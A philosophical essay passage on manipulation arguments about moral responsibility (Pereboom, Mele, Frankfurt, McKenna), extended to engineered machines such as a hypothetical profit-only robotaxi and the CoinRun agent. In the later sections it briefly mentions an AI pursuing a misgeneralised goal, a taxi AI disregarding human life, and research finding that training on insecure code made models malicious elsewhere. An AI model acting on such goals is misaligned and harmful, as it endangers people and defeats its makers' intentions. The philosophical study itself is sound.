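Derk Pereboom uses manipulation to argue that nobody deserves blame if determinism is true. His argument, which he published in *Living Without Free Will* (2001) and revised in 2014, concerns Professor Plum, who kills someone called White for selfish reasons. Plum is not acting on an irresistible urge. He approves of his desire to kill White, he can understand moral reasons, and he would have decided differently if his reasons had been different enough. He therefore meets the conditions for responsibility that Frankfurt, Wallace, and Fischer and Ravizza propose. Pereboom then gives four versions of how Plum came to decide:

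1. Neuroscientists can control Plum's brain by radio. Just before he deliberates about White, they press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish, and this guarantees that he decides to kill.
2. The neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life, so that his reasoning is often selfish. In his circumstances, this guarantees the same decision.
3. Nobody programmed Plum, but his family and community trained him to reason selfishly when he was too young to resist, with the same result.
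4. Plum grew up in an ordinary way in a world where determinism is true. Earlier causes that he did not control still guarantee that he decides to kill White.

Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum is not responsible in the first case. He argues that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that could make Plum responsible in one and not the other. For instance, it should not matter whether the neuroscientists act on the day or thirty years earlier, or whether they use radio or strict training. If he is right on both points, Plum is not responsible in the fourth case either. Pereboom thinks the best explanation for this is that Plum's decision results from causes beyond his control in all four cases.

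The argument concerns what Pereboom calls basic desert. In this sense, someone deserves blame just because she knowingly did wrong, whether or not blaming her will do any good. Pereboom would still allow people to protest against Plum's act, protect themselves from him and try to reform him.

The third version of Plum resembles JoJo, whom Wolf excused because his father's training left him unable to see that he was doing wrong. But Pereboom's Plum can understand moral reasons, so Wolf's condition would not excuse him. The argument is hard to answer partly because Plum has all the abilities that other theories require, and the argument relies only on where his reasoning came from.

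### Whether the manipulated agent is to blame

One way to resist Pereboom's argument is to find a difference between two of his cases. Mele argued in 2005 that determinism does not explain why Plum seems blameless in the first case. Suppose the neuroscientists' device had a small chance of failing and leaving Plum unable to act. The killing would not have been inevitable, but if the device worked, Plum would seem just as blameless. Mele concludes that Plum seems blameless because he was manipulated, and in ordinary determinism nobody bypasses a person's control over his own mind.

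This works well for the first case, but the others are harder. A newborn baby has no developed capacity to assess his values, so programmers who start at birth have nothing to bypass. Mele illustrates the difficulty with a goddess called Diana, who can work out everything that will follow from her actions. She puts together a fertilised egg so that the man who grows from it, Ernie, will do a particular thing thirty years later. Ernie grows up normally, and no one interferes with his mind. If Diana's design means that Ernie is not responsible, it is hard to see why a man who grew from an identical egg formed by chance would be, since neither man controlled his own beginnings. Mele takes no side on whether determinism excludes responsibility.

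Suppose Sally's brainwashers never restore her old values, and she spends the next twenty years killing people. She reads, travels, hears her victims' families in court, and remains pleased with herself. The brainwashing seems a weaker excuse for her latest murder than for her first. Perhaps it excused her at first mainly because she had had no chance to question her new values. If so, how she came by those values matters because it affected her chance to question them, not for its own sake.

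Harry Frankfurt held that a person is responsible for acting on desires she wholeheartedly accepts, however she came by them. He argued that circumstances beyond our control form all of us, and that manipulators are just another such circumstance. On his view, if they give someone a new character and not merely a stray impulse, she is responsible for what she does with it, so Sally is to blame for the murder.

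It is hard to believe that Sally is responsible for the murder, but some of our reluctance to blame her may have other sources. The brainwashers have wronged her terribly, and we feel sorry for the kind woman they destroyed. They are also obviously to blame for the murder, so we may feel no need to blame anyone else. Frankfurt can accept all this and still hold Sally responsible, because being wronged does not stop her from being to blame for what she does afterwards.

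Research on ordinary judgments gives him some support. In a study Chandra Sripada reported in 2012, people read about a man who had been secretly conditioned to kill. They excused him largely to the extent that they thought the conditioning had given him false information or desires at odds with his deeper self. These are faults in the man's present state of mind, not in his history as such. Brainwashing that causes no such faults is hard to imagine, so readers may not be imagining Sally as Mele describes her.

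Michael McKenna answered Pereboom in 2008 by going through the four cases in reverse order. People normally think that someone like Plum in the fourth case, an ordinary man who kills for selfish reasons, can be responsible. At the least, nobody should assume at the start that determinism excuses him, since this is what Pereboom is trying to prove. If no neighbouring cases differ in a way that matters, it is not clear that Plum lacks responsibility in the first case either. McKenna adds that Plum would still have a rich mental life much like anyone else's under such thorough manipulation, but that readers tend to forget this and picture a puppet.

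Pereboom replies that a reader who is undecided about the fourth case should be open to learning from the first, where the causes of Plum's decision are easier to see. But the same reader could learn from the fourth case that a man can act for his own reasons even when something outside him guaranteed what those reasons would be. McKenna needs to show only that the argument leaves open whether Plum is responsible, and he seems to succeed, though he doesn't show that Plum deserves to suffer.

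Like Frankfurt, Arpaly ignores how people came by their desires, though she does not require them to accept those desires. In a review of her book *Unprincipled Virtue*, Pianalto reports her view that people can rightly blame a serial killer for what he does, even if his mother abused him as a boy. Arpaly also mentions Patty Hearst, the heiress whom a revolutionary group kidnapped in 1974. Hearst later joined her captors in robbing a bank, and a jury convicted her although her lawyers argued that the group had brainwashed her. Arpaly stresses that blaming someone does not settle whether to punish them. Even people who thought Hearst guilty could disagree about how much of her sentence she should serve, which President Carter shortened before President Clinton pardoned her.

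### Robots with an engineered character

Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä apply Mele's theory to machines in "Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents" (2019). They argue that a robot's history would keep it from being responsible even if it had every ability that responsibility requires. Engineers design its goals and values, and it cannot shed them. As Altehenger and colleagues quote them, a robot's goals and values are "necessarily manipulated". Hakli and Mäkelä intend this as a conceptual point about all robots, including future ones.

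Sally's history differs from a robot's. She had values and the ability to revise them, and the brainwashers bypassed that ability. Tesber had no earlier values for its engineers to erase. It is more like Ernie, whom Diana designed from the beginning, and philosophers disagree about whether Ernie is responsible. If design alone excuses him, Hakli and Mäkelä must explain why chance would not. Otherwise, their argument might also excuse human beings.

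Whether robots can shed their goals depends on how engineers build them. Altehenger and colleagues note that a machine can acquire new desires by learning, much as people acquire desires beyond those they were born with. That weakens the claim that robots by their nature keep the values they start with. But engineers may also control what a machine learns from, so a machine that learns isn't necessarily in charge of its values. Some companies can also change a machine's goals while it is in use. A taxi company that can do this is like the neuroscientists with the radio in Pereboom's first case, whereas human parents' control over a child gradually declines.

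Altehenger and colleagues give a reply that does not depend on any of this. Calling Travis, the human taxi driver, blameworthy in the attributability sense means that his act shows he is ruthless and that disapproval is fitting. He may have become ruthless because of an unfortunate childhood or because evil neuroscientists manipulated him. Either history would explain his ruthlessness without making him any less ruthless. So if Tesber has the same disregard for life and acts on it, the engineers' part in producing that disregard is no objection to calling Tesber ruthless.

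The reply works if the agent really has the bad quality, but that condition is harder to meet in the medical cases. If the schoolteacher still cared about his stepdaughter and the tumour had damaged his ability to act on it, his behaviour gave a false picture of him. His earlier life is evidence about whether he still cared. Arpaly and Schroeder's idea that a motive counts for less when it conflicts with the rest of a personality could also help him, because his urges apparently conflicted with much of what he had cared about for forty years. It would not help Sally, whose new values all fit together, or Tesber, which has only one goal when it is on the road.

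The reply does not carry over to accountability. A man whose parents never let him near water is still a poor swimmer, but it would be unfair to fine him for it. Altehenger and colleagues allow that Travis's history may make it unfair to sanction him, but take no position on whether it does. They also point out that the main defenders of manipulation arguments are writing about basic desert. Someone could therefore agree with Pereboom that no machine or human being deserves to suffer, and still call Tesber ruthless.

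To hold Tesber accountable, we would have to show that it had a fair opportunity to be different. It had none before the engineers chose its goal, because it did not exist. Afterwards it could judge a change to that goal only by how much profit the change would bring. Travis may not have chosen his greed either, but he has lived among people who care about one another and has presumably heard many times that life matters more than money. If he can understand this and act on it, he has had an opportunity that Tesber never had.

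Suppose a future machine could understand moral criticism, had heard a great deal of it, and could change its goals in response. It would be odd to excuse that machine because engineers gave it its first goals, while holding Ben accountable for values his elders gave him. People who think only a feeling agent can suffer a sanction would still object, but their objection would concern what the machine is, not its history. Hakli and Mäkelä's argument therefore seems to give a reason to doubt the accountability of machines that cannot question their goals, not of every machine engineers might build.

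### Upbringing, illness, design and training

Nearly everyone's first goals came from outside, so an outside origin matters less than several other ways in which agents whose goals were shaped by others can differ. The table compares some examples.

| Source of the goal | Who set it | Could the agent revise it? | Did anyone foresee the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upbringing: Ben's clan | The elders, on purpose | Perhaps, if he could hear and consider other views | The elders did, and approved |
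| Illness: the schoolteacher's tumour | Nobody | Hardly, until surgeons removed the tumour | Nobody, the first time |
| Medicine: gambling on dopamine agonists | Nobody, though a doctor prescribed the drug | Sometimes, by telling the doctor and changing the dose | Doctors can now foresee the risk, but not who will be affected |
| Design: Tesber | The engineers, on purpose | Only as far as the engineers allowed | They could easily have foreseen it |
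| Training: the CoinRun agent | Nobody, though researchers chose the rewards and the levels | No | Not in the training levels, where both goals looked the same |

Who set the goal makes little difference to the agent's own blame. If the schoolteacher's enemy had planted the tumour, we would have someone else to blame, but the schoolteacher would have had the same urges and the same chance of resisting them. Pereboom replies similarly to critics who say that Plum is blameless only because other people were using him. He replaces the neuroscientists with a machine that forms by accident and has the same effect, and expects readers to find Plum no more responsible.

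Whether an agent had a chance to revise a goal affects whether it is fair to hold him to account. Ben's case depends heavily on this. If he lived in a town, knew people from outside the clan and dismissed what they said, he had a chance that a boy in a closed valley would not have had. Illness can excuse more than a bad upbringing for the same reason, even when the two people had equally little to do with how their troubles began. A patient cannot stop a tumour pressing on his brain by reflecting, but an adult can sometimes reflect on what his parents taught him and reject it.

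A very bad upbringing can leave someone with little ability to reflect. Glover describes Hitler's childhood but calls him "Mr. H", and readers only gradually realise who he is. His father beat him, his mother and the dog, and once gave the boy 230 strokes of the cane. He grew up rigid, resentful and obsessed with cleanliness. Glover finds no illness, and no better self hidden by some condition. The hatred was Hitler's own, so a negative judgment of his character is correct. But Glover adds that none of us can be certain how we would have turned out after such a childhood, though many people survive similar ones without becoming murderers.

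Glover met the same difficulty when he interviewed patients with antisocial personality disorder in a secure hospital. Their psychiatrists thought that perhaps 80 per cent had had terrible childhoods. He recommends what he calls a dual response, continuing to resent such people's attitudes to their victims while remembering that they are victims too. He thinks it might also be unfair to exempt them from resentment altogether, because that would exclude them from part of ordinary human relationships, and those relationships may be their only chance to change.

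Responding with both disapproval and sympathy makes sense for human beings such as the patients, who did terrible things and also suffered terribly. It fits machines less well. Engineers who gave Tesber a bad goal did not harm it, unless having a bad goal is a misfortune for a thing that may not be able to suffer. If people disapprove of Tesber's ruthlessness, there may be no sympathy to restrain them, and no relationship that would lead Tesber to change. It would be more sensible to demand change from whoever can rewrite the goal.

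Another of Glover's thought experiments shows how unreliable our feelings about illness can be. Suppose that schizophrenia has made a friendly man sullen and aggressive for decades. If doctors discovered a cure and he became friendly again, people would conclude that the aggression was part of the illness. Without a cure, they may come to accept it as part of who he is. Yet the aggression would be the same in either case, and what it revealed about him at the time can hardly depend on later discoveries. Surgeons could operate on the schoolteacher, which makes it easy to blame the tumour, but his acts would have had the same cause if they could not. People may likewise be tempted to treat a machine's fault as separate from the machine because engineers can often retrain it.

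### The makers' share

How much blame falls on the people who set a goal depends partly on whether anyone foresaw the result. Elena Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argues that all moral responsibility for a machine belongs to the people who set its goals. She accepts that some AI systems are agents in a minimal sense, since they act on their surroundings according to a goal. But she holds that an adult human pursues her own goals, while a machine pursues those of its designers. Any further goals the machine sets itself are only sub-goals that help it achieve the ones its designers gave it.

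Popa's main example is a program that monitors a user's mental health. When the information is unclear, the program overestimates the risk that the user will harm himself, and advises him to get help. Explaining this requires knowing that the designers wanted to encourage people to seek help, because the program's calculations alone don't explain it. If the program wrongly decides that a user has recovered and he becomes ill again, Popa would look first at the people who designed and trained it, and also at the medical staff who thought it suitable for him. Elsewhere she includes the institutions that approve such systems.

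She thinks we should judge a system by the values it was supposed to respect as well as by its goal. In another example, a toy robot learns to entertain a child by running around the flat, and injures the child in a collision. In a sense, the robot did what its designers wanted, but they should have made sure it did so safely. By this standard, Tesber's makers cannot defend themselves by saying they only asked it to make money.

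Popa's argument about the makers is convincing, but it does not show that a machine could never be to blame. The purpose a machine serves may differ from the goal it pursues. The CoinRun agent ran to the end of the level, which was neither what its makers wanted nor a step towards it. Popa could call this a failure of design, as she does with the toy. The designers would then be responsible for that failure, but running past the coin would still not be their goal. Even when makers choose a goal, the agent can come to have it too. Ben's elders taught him to avenge insults because it served the family, and that desire is now his as well as theirs.

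Others worry about the effects of blaming machines. In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, Wasserziehr criticises describing AI in human terms, even in words such as "hallucinating". According to the article's introduction, treating AI as a moral agent makes people forget that it is a tool built by people with their own, often corporate, interests, and so helps its creators avoid responsibility. The experiment on publicised AI failures suggests that this danger is real, since a moral violation made participants think worse of the AI but not of the organisation behind it.

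The obvious reply is that an agent and those who shaped its desires can both be to blame. Mele's brainwashers are murderers whether or not Frankfurt is right about Sally, and if he is right, her blame does not reduce theirs. But in a legal settlement one party often pays less when another pays more, and public attention is limited, so Wasserziehr's warning can be sound advice even if the machine is blameworthy.

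How much blame the makers deserve depends on what they wanted and what they knew. A company that builds a taxi to value only profit shows that it cares little about people in the road. But a company that took great care may deserve no blame for a first accident that nobody could have predicted. Popa agrees that people are not to blame for what they could not fully control, although she wants to look at institutions as well as individuals. If the company can change the taxi's goal but leaves the taxi on the road after that accident, ignorance no longer excuses the company.

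Published research also limits what makers can claim not to have known. Before anyone had reported that training a model on insecure code or bad medical advice could make it malicious in other areas, a company could have done this innocently. A company that does it now without testing the result is like Ada after her neighbour warned her about the jar.
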